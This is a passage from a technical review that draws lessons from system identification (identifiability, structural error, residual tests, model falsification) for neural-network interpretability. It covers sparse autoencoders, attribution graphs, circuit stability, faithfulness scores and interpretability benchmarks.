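All of these fit the data about equally well. The most popular choice is to penalize a large remainder, which assumes that the theory explains as much as it could. That assumption can be false. Giampiccolo and colleagues fixed the prey's birth rate at each of 50 values and retrained the network each time. Below about 2, the rate did not affect the fit, and the network's contribution was not smallest at the true rate. In a simulation of two chemicals that spread and react, Takeishi and Kalousis found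 that the same penalty did not recover the true rates of spreading. The product of two penalties had a local minimum at the true rates, but an engineer with real data would have had no reason to prefer it.

Takeishi and Kalousis therefore suggest postponing the choice. They train the remainder to adapt to any $\theta_T$, then plot the penalty against $\theta_T$ without retraining. A flat plot is a reason not to interpret the parameter. In real data on algae and the microscopic animals that eat them, the penalty barely changed with the algae's growth rate.

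Restricting where the remainder can act often works better than penalizing its size. In a model of cell death with eight variables, Giampiccolo and colleagues replaced one variable's whole equation with a network and estimated the nine parameters in the other equations. They checked whether each parameter was identifiable by looking for combined changes in the physical and network parameters that left the output unchanged. Two of the nine passed, and their estimates were within 0.4% of the true values without noise and about 5% with it. The other seven were off by 80% or more, some by a factor of a hundred. These errors came from the physical parameters compensating for one another, not from the network. Fixing two of the physical parameters at their true values made two more identifiable. In a model of sugar metabolism in yeast, where a network again replaced one equation, every parameter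 estimate was within 2% of the true value without noise. With noise, the worst error among the identifiable parameters was 53%, though fitting the complete equations to the same data gave similarly large errors.

The engineer can also put priors on the physical parameters. Hotvedt, Grimstad and Imsland (2020), who modelled the choke valve that throttles the flow from an oil well, argued that such priors can keep a hybrid model physically interpretable even when its parameters are not identifiable. The priors keep the parameters near values the engineer considers plausible, so where the data add no information, the engineer should report those values as assumptions.

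### When parameters absorb missing physics

A model with too little flexibility has the opposite problem. The two water tanks mentioned earlier have become a standard benchmark. As long as nothing overflows, the levels $x_1$ in the upper tank and $x_2$ in the lower one follow

$$\dot{x}_1 = -k_1\sqrt{x_1} + k_4u, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = k_2\sqrt{x_1} - k_3\sqrt{x_2}$$

where $u$ is the pump's voltage. The square roots come from Bernoulli's principle, by which water leaves a tank faster when the level is higher. The full model also includes the overflow. Schoukens and Ljung report what happened when its builders added two terms for losses in the flow, $k_5x_1$ and $k_6x_2$.

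| Model | Task | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Physical equations | Simulation, test data | 5.93% |
| Physical equations with loss terms | Simulation, test data | 1.78% |
| Black box | Simulation | 4.62% |
| Black box | One step ahead | 0.057% |

The loss terms improved the model far more than real losses could explain. They must have been compensating for other defects, perhaps including uncalibrated level sensors. The extended model is the best of the three for simulating the tanks, but its $k_5$ is not a measurement of friction.

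The black box's error is about 80 times larger in simulation than in one-step-ahead prediction. In simulation, the model receives only the pump's voltages and predicts the water levels for the whole record. In one-step-ahead prediction, it also receives the measured levels so far and predicts the level four seconds later, when the water has hardly moved. Neural networks can show a similar gap. Replacing one layer with a simpler model, while taking every other activation from the real network, is close to a test of one-step prediction. If a researcher replaces all the layers at once, the errors can build up as they do in simulation.

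O’Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, presents an even simpler case, from a study with Jenný Brynjarsdóttir. A machine turns effort $x$ into work $y$. In theory $y=\beta x$, with a true efficiency of $\beta=0.65$, but friction reduces the real output to $0.65x/(1+0.05x)$. An engineer who ignores friction and fits a straight line through the origin gets these estimates, with standard deviations in brackets:

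| Observations | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

More data make the engineer more confident in the wrong value. With 91 observations, the true efficiency is more than six standard deviations from the estimate in the first column and 17 in the second. The engineer doesn't know the true value but can see that the estimates in the two columns conflict, which could not happen so consistently if the line were right.

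Predictions suffer as well. In O'Hagan's second example, an object heats up and then cools, and the model has the wrong cooling curve. An engineer with 91 observations from before the peak, up to time 2, would predict the peak at time 3.61 with a standard deviation of 0.13, but the object peaks at 2.24. *Calibration of a Natural History Model* (2014) applies the same concern to parameters with no physical meaning, pointing out that a setting which fits one output poorly may predict another well, so tuning to the first can worsen predictions of the second.

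Statisticians often add a discrepancy term $\delta(x)$ to the model, with a prior that favours smooth functions. For the machine, this widens the range of plausible efficiencies and stops it from narrowing around a wrong value. But the range still misses 0.65, and predictions are reliable only between the observed levels of effort. The reason, as Takeishi and Kalousis explained, is that for any $\beta$ some $\delta$ makes the model match reality. O'Hagan advises using what one knows about the discrepancy. Friction wastes no work at zero effort and more as effort grows, and building that into $\delta$ improves the chance of finding the right efficiency.

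*General Bayesian L2 calibration of mathematical models* (2021) notes that, with a discrepancy term of this kind, the value being estimated depends on the prior chosen for that term. It describes an alternative that removes this ambiguity by defining the target as the parameter value that brings the model closest to reality in squared distance. But for the machine, the target would still differ from its efficiency, at 0.565 over one range of effort and 0.529 over the other.

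### The best wrong model

Ljung, in *A shift in paradigm for system identification*, writes the mean square error as the sum of a squared bias and a variance. A more flexible model structure usually has less bias and more variance. Schoukens and Ljung split the difference between a measurement and a simulation in a similar way:

$$y - h(u,\hat\theta_N) = \nu + \big[h_0(u) - h(u,\theta_u^*)\big] + \big[h(u,\theta_u^*) - h(u,\hat\theta_N)\big]$$

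Here $h_0$ is the true system, $h$ the model, $\hat\theta_N$ the estimate from $N$ data points and $\theta_u^*$ the value that the estimate approaches as $N$ grows. The first term is noise that no model could predict. The first bracket is the structural error, which stays the same size no matter how much data the engineer collects. The second bracket is the random error, whose typical size shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt N$. In the machine's first column, the standard deviation falls from 0.029 to 0.012, but the gap between 0.565 and 0.65 remains.

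When the model structure is too small to contain the system, the estimate converges to the best possible approximation, as Ljung (2013), in *System Identification Overview*, puts it. What counts as best depends on the input, hence the subscript in $\theta_u^*$. For linear systems, an expression from Ljung's textbook shows exactly how. Let $U(k)$ and $Y(k)$ be the components of the input and output at the $k$-th frequency, $G(k,\theta)$ the model's response there and $H(k)$ a fixed model of the noise. Least squares then minimises

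$$\sum_k \frac{|Y(k) - G(k,\theta)\,U(k)|^2}{|H(k)|^2}$$

Noise that is unrelated to the input does not move the minimum in the long run, so we can leave it out and write $Y(k) = G_0(k)\,U(k)$, where $G_0$ is the true response. This gives

$$\theta_u^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_k \big|G_0(k) - G(k,\theta)\big|^2\,\frac{|U(k)|^2}{|H(k)|^2}$$

Fitting weights the model's error at each frequency by the input's power there. Suppose a system passes slow signals at full strength and halves fast ones, but the model allows only a single gain for both. If 90% of the input's power is slow and the noise is equally strong at all frequencies, the best gain is 0.95. If 90% is fast, the best gain is 0.55. Each is the best single gain for its own input but would be badly wrong for the other.

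The distribution of the input's amplitudes also affects the fit. Schoukens and Ljung fit a line $y=au$ to the curve $y=\arctan u$, which is steep near zero and flattens out. A Gaussian input gives a steeper line than a sine wave because it is near zero most of the time, while the sine wave is mostly near its extremes. When structural error outweighs the noise, they advise replacing the noise model $H$ with a weight that reflects where the intended use can tolerate errors.

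When fitting a partial model of a neural network, the mix of prompts determines which errors count most, as the input's power does in system identification. If a second mechanism handles 5% of the prompts, a circuit chosen for its average score can leave out that mechanism with little loss in score. A researcher who cares about those prompts has to give them more weight or report the circuit's error on them separately.

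### Error bars that are too narrow

The textbook formula for the variance of a fitted slope is $\sigma_e^2/(N\,\mathbb{E}[u^2])$, where $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the residuals. It assumes the residuals do not depend on the input. Structural error breaks this assumption, even when the residuals are uncorrelated with the input.

Take $y=u^3$ with no noise at all, and let $u$ be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The best line has slope $\mathbb{E}[u^4]/\mathbb{E}[u^2]=3$, which leaves the residual $e=u^3-3u$. This is uncorrelated with $u$, but it is largest for extreme values of $u$, and those are the points that pull hardest on the slope. The true variance of the slope exceeds the textbook value by the factor

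$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[u^2e^2]}{\mathbb{E}[u^2]\,\mathbb{E}[e^2]} = \frac{42}{1\times 6} = 7$$

so the standard error should be 2.6 times as wide. For $y=u^n$ with odd $n$, the factor is $2n+1$.

Schoukens and Ljung found the same thing in real measurements. For a wing in a wind tunnel, the spread between eight experiments with different random inputs was about three times what the theory predicted. For an electronic version of the Duffing oscillator, the spread was about 1.6 times the prediction. They know of no general formula that gives reliable bounds in this situation, and recommend repeating the experiment with new inputs and measuring the spread. Hildebrand and Gevers (2004) explain that the variance depends on the structural error when the input is random, but that for some methods this dependence disappears when the input is fixed. With those methods, repeating the experiment with the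 same input shows only the effect of the noise.

Even this remedy corrects only the error bar around $\theta_u^*$. If the engineer repeats the machine experiment a hundred times with efforts between 0.1 and 4, all the estimates will scatter around 0.565. The engineer has to try a different range of effort to see that something is wrong with the line.

### What feature dictionaries leave out

Schoukens and Ljung recommend fitting the most complex model that is practical and then simplifying it, because this gives the smallest variance and makes the simple model's reliability easier to assess. Interpretability researchers can skip the first step because they already have the network.

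A sparse autoencoder has the grey-box form, with the sum of dictionary entries as the part that people hope to understand:

$$h = Dz + \varepsilon$$

The reconstruction error $\varepsilon$ is the part of the activation that the dictionary misses, and the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ controls how large it is. With no penalty and enough entries, $\varepsilon$ can be zero, but then $z$ only rewrites the activation in different coordinates without explaining it. Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionaries for GPT-2 left 11% to 17% of the variance unexplained, depending on the design.

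That percentage is a poor guide to how much the omission matters. In *SAE Reconstruction Errors Are (Empirically) Pathological*, Wes Gurnee (2024) replaced GPT-2 small's activations with their reconstructions, and then with random points at the same distance from the originals. The reconstructions disturbed the model's predictions roughly two to four and a half times as much as the random points did. The error is also more predictable than noise would be. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) used a linear map from the activation to predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its length. They also found that larger dictionaries mostly do poorly on the same passages of text as smaller ones. This is what one would expect from structural error, and it suggests that adding entries alone will not remove all of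 it.

An attribution graph shows how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. To build one, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing*, first train a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the output of the network's MLPs instead of copying their input. The counterpart of simulation error is how often the most likely next token changes when the transcoder replaces all the MLPs. With their best transcoder, it changed in about half of cases in an 18-layer language model.

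To draw the graph, they then make the replacement reproduce the network's output exactly for the given prompt. They keep the attention patterns from the original run and add an error node at every layer and token position, which holds the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's. The exact match is not evidence for the graph, because the error nodes would make up the difference even if the transcoder's features were random. Error nodes have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, since nothing in the graph explains their values.

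The useful figure is how much of the output depends on error nodes, which Ameisen and colleagues measure with two scores. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or from the prompt's tokens, with more weight for nodes that matter more to the output. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output without starting at an error node. The scores can differ a lot. If every node gets 10% of its input from error nodes, completeness is 90%, but only $0.9^5$, or 59%, of the influence along five-step paths traces back to the prompt. Neither score covers the attention patterns, which the graph holds fixed, so even when the error nodes are small, the graph can omit a mechanism that works by changing where the model attends.

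In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported that it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure depends on their judgement, and is probably the most informative of the three for someone deciding whether to use the method on a new prompt.

### How much circuits vary

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats a circuit as an estimate and measures its variance. The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the version of Llama trained to follow instructions. The tasks were completing the sentence about John and Mary, subject–verb agreement, and "greater-than", in which the model must end a range of years with a year later than the first.

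One study began with single connections in GPT-2 small. For each prompt, it replaced a connection's value with the value from an altered prompt and recorded the change in the model's score. The standard deviation of this effect across prompts was often about half its mean. Computing the effect for every connection is slow, so most researchers estimate it from gradients. The simplest such method, edge attribution patching, multiplies the change in an activation by the slope of the score with respect to that activation. The standard deviation of these estimates often exceeded their mean.

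Part of this variation comes from the network itself, and a better method would not reduce it. For example, a connection that matters equally on half of the prompts and not at all on the others has a standard deviation equal to its mean. Averaging over 100 prompts gives a mean for such a connection that is accurate to about 10%. That error becomes a problem when the researcher applies a cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.100 and a connection's true average is 0.105, its measured average will fall below the cutoff in about a third of samples, and a network has many connections near any cutoff.

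Méloux and colleagues measured the result by bootstrapping. They drew 100 new data sets from the original prompts with replacement, so each set omitted some prompts and repeated others. They then extracted a circuit from each set. They also tried newly generated data sets and paraphrased prompts. The Jaccard index is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

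| Change to the data | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 44% |
| New data sets of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

For two circuits of equal size, an index of 0.561 means that each circuit shares 72% of its connections with the other. The circuits varied more in the Llama models than in GPT-2, and training to follow instructions made little difference. The bootstrap gave the lowest overlap, which is odd because a fresh sample normally varies about as much as a resampled one. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that the general mechanism is somewhat robust to changes in wording. But they did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

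The choice of method mattered even more. They extracted circuits from the instruction-following Llama with seven combinations of settings, such as how effects were estimated and whether they were averaged by mean or median. On the greater-than task, one circuit had 10 connections and the most typical one had 28. The two shared only three connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086), yet both disagreed with the model on only about 20% of prompts. On the task with John and Mary, the lowest index was 0.071, or a single shared connection. This result is weaker evidence because all seven circuits for the task disagreed with the model at least 69% of the time, and there is little reason to expect failed explanations to match.

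The strength of the intervention also affected which connections were selected. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues created the altered prompts by adding random noise to the vectors that represent the tokens, at amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The overlap between circuits was most variable at an amplitude of around 0.2. Because the selected connections changed with the amplitude, a circuit found at one amplitude describes how the model responds to disturbances of that size.

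One paper recommends reporting the overlap between circuits under at least 100 bootstrap resamples, and tentatively suggests a mean Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. It recommends adding a warning about the structure of any circuit that scores lower, and reporting how the circuit changes with the settings and the strength of the intervention. The evidence covers three simple tasks and one family of methods, and the paper computes exact effects only for GPT-2 small. Instability also doesn't prove that several circuits fit equally well, since better estimates or more prompts might remove some of it.

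Circuit size affects how the threshold should be interpreted. If one connection changes in a circuit of six, the index falls to 0.71. Two circuits that each contain a random 90% of a network's connections would score 0.82 and pass. It would be better to report the index with the circuit's size and the overlap expected by chance. The index also weights every connection equally, so a circuit can fail the test even when its important connections are stable.

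The index can also be high when the circuit is wrong, just as 91 observations gave a precise but wrong efficiency for the machine. If all the prompts come from one template, resampling them will keep returning the circuit that suits that template. The researcher should extract the circuit again using a different kind of prompt and treat a large change as a sign of structural error, which a narrower error bar would hide.

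## Testing the model against data it has not seen

After fitting a model, the engineer returns to Schoukens and Ljung's questions of whether it conflicts with the data or with prior knowledge, and whether it solves the user's problem.

Whether data contradict a model and whether the model is good enough to use are separate questions. Suppose a model treats the immersion heater's heating as proportional to voltage and is correct at 100 volts. At 105 volts it predicts about 5% too little heat. Readings from a good thermometer would contradict it, but it may still be good enough for a user who stays within that range and can tolerate a 5% error. Conversely, no blood test on a patient with healthy kidneys would contradict a model that has the liver and kidney rates reversed, but the model would mislead a doctor if the kidneys failed.

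### Fresh data, and two ways to run the model

The most common check is cross-validation. The engineer sets some data aside before fitting, runs the model on their inputs, and compares its output $\hat y$ with the measurements $y$, whose average is $\bar y$:

$$\text{fit} = 100\left(1 - \sqrt{\frac{\sum_t (y(t)-\hat y(t))^2}{\sum_t (y(t)-\bar y)^2}}\right)\%$$

The fit score is one minus the square root of the fraction of variance left unexplained, so a perfect model scores 100% and one that always outputs the average scores 0%. A fit of 90% leaves only 1% of the variance unexplained. A circuit that explains 60–80% of behavioural variance, the typical range that Barez and colleagues give, would have a fit of only 37–55%. Validation data no longer count as unseen once they influence the model. An engineer who tries fifty model structures and keeps the one with the best validation score needs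 a third data set to judge it.

The water tanks showed that a model can look far better in one-step prediction than in simulation. Schoukens and Ljung illustrate one reason with a very simple example, in which the true system is

$$y(t) = y(t-1) + u(t) + C$$

and the model leaves out the constant $C$. If the model receives the measured $y(t-1)$ at each step, its prediction is always off by $C$. If it has to simulate, using its own previous output instead, it is off by $Ct$ after $t$ steps. With $C=0.01$, the error after 1,000 steps is 0.01 in the first case and 10 in the second. A controller that reads a sensor at every step needs only good predictions, but a designer who wants to know how the system would respond to a new input needs a good simulation.

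### What the residuals reveal

The engineer also looks for patterns in the residuals $e(t) = y(t)-\hat y(t)$. Two standard tests measure their correlation with their own past and with the input $u$, after subtracting the means:

$$\rho_e(\tau) = \frac{\sum_t e(t)\,e(t-\tau)}{\sum_t e(t)^2}, \qquad \rho_{eu}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_t e(t)\,u(t-\tau)}{\sqrt{\sum_t e(t)^2\,\sum_t u(t)^2}}$$

If the residuals are white noise unrelated to the input, each of these numbers (except $\rho_e(0)$, which is always 1) has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt N$. With 1,000 measurements, about 95% of the numbers should lie between −0.062 and 0.062, so one in twenty falling slightly outside that range is no cause for concern.

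| Pattern in the residuals | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated with past inputs | The model misses part of the system's linear response | Make the linear part more flexible |
| Correlated with their own past, but not with inputs | The disturbance has a memory | Add a model of the noise, which improves predictions |
| Correlated with future inputs | Someone or something set the input in response to the output | Treat the data as coming from a feedback loop |
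| No correlation | No linear pattern remains | Test for nonlinear errors |

A model can pass both tests and still be useless. Let $y(t)=u(t)^2-1$, where $u$ is Gaussian white noise with variance 1. The best linear model always predicts zero, so the residual is $u^2-1$. This residual is uncorrelated with its own past, and it is also uncorrelated with $u$, since $\mathbb{E}[u^3-u]=0$. Correlating it with $u^2$ would expose the error, but the engineer has to think of trying that. Schoukens and Ljung note that engineers often skip general tests of this kind because the number of combinations to examine and the amount of data needed both grow quickly. If the input is periodic, a simpler check is to compare the residuals with the variation between periods, which measures the noise. Residuals well above that level indicate structural error.

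For a circuit, the residual could be the difference between the network's margin and the circuit's margin on each prompt. Separate prompts have no order in time, so correlation with the past makes sense only along the tokens of one text. But a researcher can correlate the residual with every recorded factor, such as name order or prompt length, and with products of factors. If the residual grows with length, the circuit leaves out something that depends on length.

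The engineer can also fit a second model that predicts the residual from the input. If the second model's response is 2% of the main model's at low frequencies and 40% at high ones, the main model is reliable only for slowly changing inputs. Engels and colleagues did something similar for the errors of sparse autoencoders.

### Not yet falsified

In the early 1990s, control engineers including Roy Smith and John Doyle, and Kameshwar Poolla and colleagues, defined precisely what it means for data to conflict with a model. They started from robust control, in which a controller has to work for every system in a set. The set consists of a nominal model, plus any unmodelled dynamics with a gain of at most $\gamma$, plus any noise up to a stated size. To validate the set, an engineer checks whether any member could have produced the recorded data. If none could, the data falsify the set. Otherwise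 the set remains unfalsified, though later data may still rule it out.

When the unmodelled part is linear and does not change over time, there is an exact test. Leave out noise and write the input and the residuals as triangular matrices:

$$T_u = \begin{pmatrix} u(0) & 0 & \cdots\\ u(1) & u(0) & \cdots\\ \vdots & \vdots & \ddots \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T_e = \begin{pmatrix} e(0) & 0 & \cdots\\ e(1) & e(0) & \cdots\\ \vdots & \vdots & \ddots \end{pmatrix}$$

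For a system that starts at rest, an unmodelled part with gain at most $\gamma$ can explain the residuals if and only if $\gamma^2\,T_u^{\top}T_u - T_e^{\top}T_e$ has no negative eigenvalue.

Suppose the input is 1 and then 0, and the residuals are 0.2 and then 0.3. The residuals have a root-sum-square size of 0.36 and the input has size 1, but the test requires $\gamma\ge0.4$. An unmodelled part that responds to 1, 0 with 0.2, 0.3 must respond to 2, 1 with 0.4, 0.8, which is 0.4 times the size of that input. The data therefore rule out a bound of $\gamma=0.38$, even though the measured residuals are within that bound and the input 2, 1 was never used.

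An engineer can make any model pass the test by allowing enough noise, so passing means little if the noise bounds are wide. With neural networks, noise can't explain a mismatch. A researcher might claim that the components outside a circuit never change the margin by more than 0.5 logits on a certain class of prompts. A single prompt could refute that claim, but not a claim about average faithfulness.

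### The oscillator that passed and then failed

Schoukens and Ljung tested models of an electronic version of the Duffing oscillator, which behaves like a mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches. They fitted a nonlinear model with two states to part of a record made with random-phase multisines. The model's simulation error on another part of that record was about 0.5%, compared with 12% for a linear model.

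They then tried a sine wave that sweeps through the frequencies. Its peak amplitude and power spectrum were almost the same as before. Near the resonance, however, the oscillator swung much further than it ever had in the first record, and the model's errors there were much larger. To check that the new states were responsible, they plotted the errors against a normalised distance

$$s^{\top}C_s^{-1}s$$

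where $s$ is the state and $C_s$ the covariance of the states in the first record. The largest errors occurred far outside the region that the first record had covered. Anyone who compared only the two inputs would have had no warning.

A simpler model was more accurate under new conditions. Reducing the nonlinear part from 30 parameters to three slightly lowered the error on data like the original, to 0.40%, and significantly lowered it on a third record, whose input reached twice the amplitude. The reduced model also had the same structure as the physical equations, although the paper notes that a different structure could produce the same inputs and outputs.

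In interpretability, testing a circuit on the sentence about John and Mary with new names is like testing a model on another part of the same record. Makou and colleagues cite research in which circuits generalised poorly to adversarial examples. A researcher could make a plot like the oscillator one by measuring how far a prompt's activations lie from those on the validation prompts. A short distance would not guarantee safety, since that kind of check often failed to detect Liu and Chen's hidden pathways.

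### Scores for circuits and dictionaries

Faithfulness is the closest counterpart of the engineer's fit. A common version compares the circuit $C$ with the full network $N$ and with a baseline $\emptyset$ in which every component has a replaced value:

$$f = \frac{m(C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(N)-m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m$ measures how strongly the network prefers the right answer. Barez and colleagues give a formula of the same shape for dictionaries, called loss recovery, which uses the network's prediction loss. The choice of baseline can change the score a great deal. Suppose the normal loss is 3.0 and the loss with the dictionary's reconstructions is 3.3. If zeroing the activations raises the loss to 12, the dictionary recovers 97%. If replacing them with their mean raises it to only 5, the same dictionary recovers 85%.

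Kevin Wang and colleagues also wanted the name circuit to be complete and minimal. A circuit is complete if removing any group of its components has the same effect on the circuit as on the whole network. Suppose either of two heads can copy a name, but the circuit includes only one. The circuit is faithful, but without that head it can no longer copy the name, while the network still can, which reveals the missing backup. A circuit is minimal if every component matters, at least when some others are absent.

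Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis by replacing activations in ways the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. If a head supposedly registers only which name is repeated, the researcher replaces its activation with one from another prompt that repeats the name in the same position. The network's behaviour should stay the same, and if it doesn't, the original activation carries something else that the network uses. The test is less strict when the hypothesis treats more details as relevant, and a hypothesis that treats every detail as relevant permits no replacements and passes automatically.

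### Running the partial model alone

As with the water tanks, a researcher can test a partial model one step at a time, restoring the true activations before each layer, or let it run on its own. A transcoder or a hypothesised algorithm can fail either test. A circuit consists of the network's own components, which give the right outputs whenever they receive all their true inputs, so a researcher can test it only by running it without some of those inputs.

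When a circuit runs alone, its components receive unusual inputs in place of the signals the circuit leaves out. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether this can make the worse of two circuits look better. They took published circuits, swapped some of their connections for others, and compared pairs of circuits of the same size. One score measured how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the network's on 100 validation prompts. In most tasks, the other score measured how often the circuit gave the network's answer on 100 further prompts. For this second score, the missing signals were always replaced with signals from other prompts.

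When both scores used replacements from other prompts, they disagreed on 4–8% of the pairs of altered circuits in four tasks with ordinary language models. When the first score used zeros instead, they disagreed on 53% of pairs in the greater-than task, and the circuit that the first score ranked higher was on average 26 percentage points worse on the second. For circuits found by automated methods, the scores disagreed on 13–24% of pairs even with replacements from other prompts. Restoring selected signals from the intact network reversed 96 of 100 selected cases.

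The unusual inputs therefore contribute to wrong rankings, but the percentages are harder to interpret. Matching probabilities and matching answers are different goals, so some disagreement would occur anyway. The second score also runs the circuit with replaced signals. The result for zeros shows that two interventions rank circuits differently, and treating the second as the standard is a judgement. A careful report would give the score under several replacements and with some true signals restored.

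### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Researchers need a threshold to decide whether a score is good enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned three ideals into statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*.

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the network should outscore each other about equally often. If $\Delta$ is the circuit's score minus the network's on a random prompt, the hypothesis is $|P(\Delta>0)-\tfrac12|<0.1$.
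- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the score of what remains should be statistically independent of the full network's score.
- **Minimality.** Removing a connection should matter more than removing a connection from a randomly added path, which presumably does nothing. The test corrects for the number of connections it examines.

The tests covered six circuits. Two came from Tracr, a tool that compiles short programs into transformer weights, so the right circuit was known. Both passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The name circuit and the greater-than circuit, the only two from GPT-2, failed all three. About 20% of the connections in the name circuit and 50% in the greater-than circuit could be removed with little loss of faithfulness.

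Both failing circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network's connections. That may be good enough for a rough description of the mechanism, but not for a complete one.

A pass in the first two tests means only that the data did not refute the ideal, so passing is easier with fewer prompts. With 20 prompts, a 5% test would need at least 17 wins to reject equivalence, and a circuit that outscores the network on 70% of prompts would win that many only about 11% of the time. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss real failures in this way. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the difference. It fails a circuit that always scores 0.001 lower than the network but passes one that scores far too high on half of the prompts and far too low on the rest.

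### Benchmark results

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is a benchmark with four tasks and five models for comparing methods under the same conditions. Distributed alignment search was the best method for locating a variable in the activations, and features from sparse autoencoders were no better than neurons for this purpose.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a public competition on this benchmark. Researchers submitted circuits at nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network, and the organisers tested them on hidden prompts. One score is the area between the curve of $f$ against circuit size and the line $f=1$, so 0 is perfect. On the task with John and Mary, the best methods scored 0.01–0.03, depending on the model, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. On hard school science questions, the best score was 0.18.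 By this measure, the new entries mostly improved only slightly on strong existing methods.

A second score, the area under the curve, rewards circuits for doing the task well. One method reached 3.20 on the John and Mary task, where an exact copy of the network would score about 1. This can happen when a circuit leaves out the components that oppose the right answer. Such a circuit may be useful for strengthening a behaviour, but it is a poor description of the network. The competition also reported large gains from using non-linear maps to locate variables. These gains call for some caution, because a flexible enough map can do the computation itself.

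The hidden prompts for the John and Mary task contained new names and objects, which guards against memorised examples but not against the kind of failure the oscillator showed. The 2026 paper on *CircuitKIT*, a software toolkit, concludes that success at recovering behaviour, matching known components or performing well in applications does not guarantee success at the other two, so the toolkit reports several measures separately.

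### Dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of its brain seemed to respond because the standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the whole analysis on a neural network with random weights as an equivalent check.

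In one demonstration, a language model with random weights processed 300 film reviews. Some of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. The network had learned nothing about sentiment, but even random weights give different words different activations, so a probe can learn which words appear in positive reviews.

The comparison can be a formal test. Run the analysis on the trained network and on $B$ randomised copies, and let $k$ be the number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network. Then

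$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

If a probe is right 74% of the time on the trained network and 60–69% of the time on 20 randomised copies, then $k=0$ and $p$ is 0.048. The probe passes the test, but at most 14 of its 24 percentage points above chance come from training. Randomising the whole network rules out only the explanation that the architecture and the probe are enough to produce the result. The researcher can also randomise a single layer to test whether the finding depends on it, and shuffle the labels to measure how much the probe can fit by itself.

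### Systems whose answer is known

Neuroscientists often compare artificial networks with brain recordings and treat the closest match as the best model. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested this practice by replacing the brain with an artificial network whose architecture they knew. They then measured how well six candidate image-recognition networks, including one with the same architecture, matched it. The conditions were unusually good, with no measurement noise and 3,000 recorded units per layer.

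One score used linear regression to predict each recorded unit from a candidate's activations. The right architecture usually scored highest, but for several layers in three of the networks a wrong one did. For some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, a recurrent network scored highest. A neuroscientist who trusted the score would have inferred feedback loops that did not exist. On the other score, which compares how two networks arrange the same images, the right architecture scored highest each time, though sometimes by a small margin.

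To measure how well a score separates right from wrong, Han and colleagues used

$$\frac{s_{\text{right}} - \bar s_{\text{wrong}}}{s_{\text{right}} + \bar s_{\text{wrong}}}$$

where $\bar s_{\text{wrong}}$ is the average score of the wrong architectures. It was higher for realistic images than for textures and noise, so the choice of inputs mattered here too. Broader questions were harder. With 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers as candidates, neither score could reliably tell which of the two families the target belonged to in many of its layers.

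They also found that AlexNet, an older image network, predicted recordings from monkeys' brains about as well as it predicted another AlexNet trained from a different starting point. At that level, a higher regression score is unlikely to show that one architecture resembles the brain more than another.

Interpretability researchers can build a network with a known mechanism, either by compiling it with Tracr or by training it to contain that mechanism, as in the InterpBench collection. In ten InterpBench tasks, Geng and colleagues found that the planted circuits gave the network's answers on at least 97% of prompts. Faithfulness scores that used zeros as replacements were still sometimes higher for other circuits. In one task, 72% of the altered versions of the planted circuit scored higher than the original, though they were on average 61 points worse at matching the network's answers.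 When the replacements came from other prompts, 1% of the altered versions scored higher.

In another task, faithfulness scores never ranked an altered circuit above the planted one, but they misranked up to 18% of the pairs of altered circuits. These errors matter for automated search, which mostly compares wrong circuits. Makou and colleagues mention a concern that results on such benchmarks may not carry over to naturally trained transformers. Because planted circuits may be an easier test, a method that passes may still fail on those transformers, though a method that fails on a planted circuit has a clear problem.

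### What a passed test leaves open

An explanation can pass a test without being the only one that could. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that asking fewer questions can only increase the number of explanations that predict every answer correctly.

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that papers often blur this distinction, and summarise their view as "validation is not identification". They list the evidence each method usually provides and the assumptions it leaves untested.

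| Method | Usual evidence | Untested assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | The output changes | The effect uses the normal pathway, and the circuit includes all the pathways |
| Steering with a dictionary feature | Behaviour changes | The dictionary's features are the network's own basic units |
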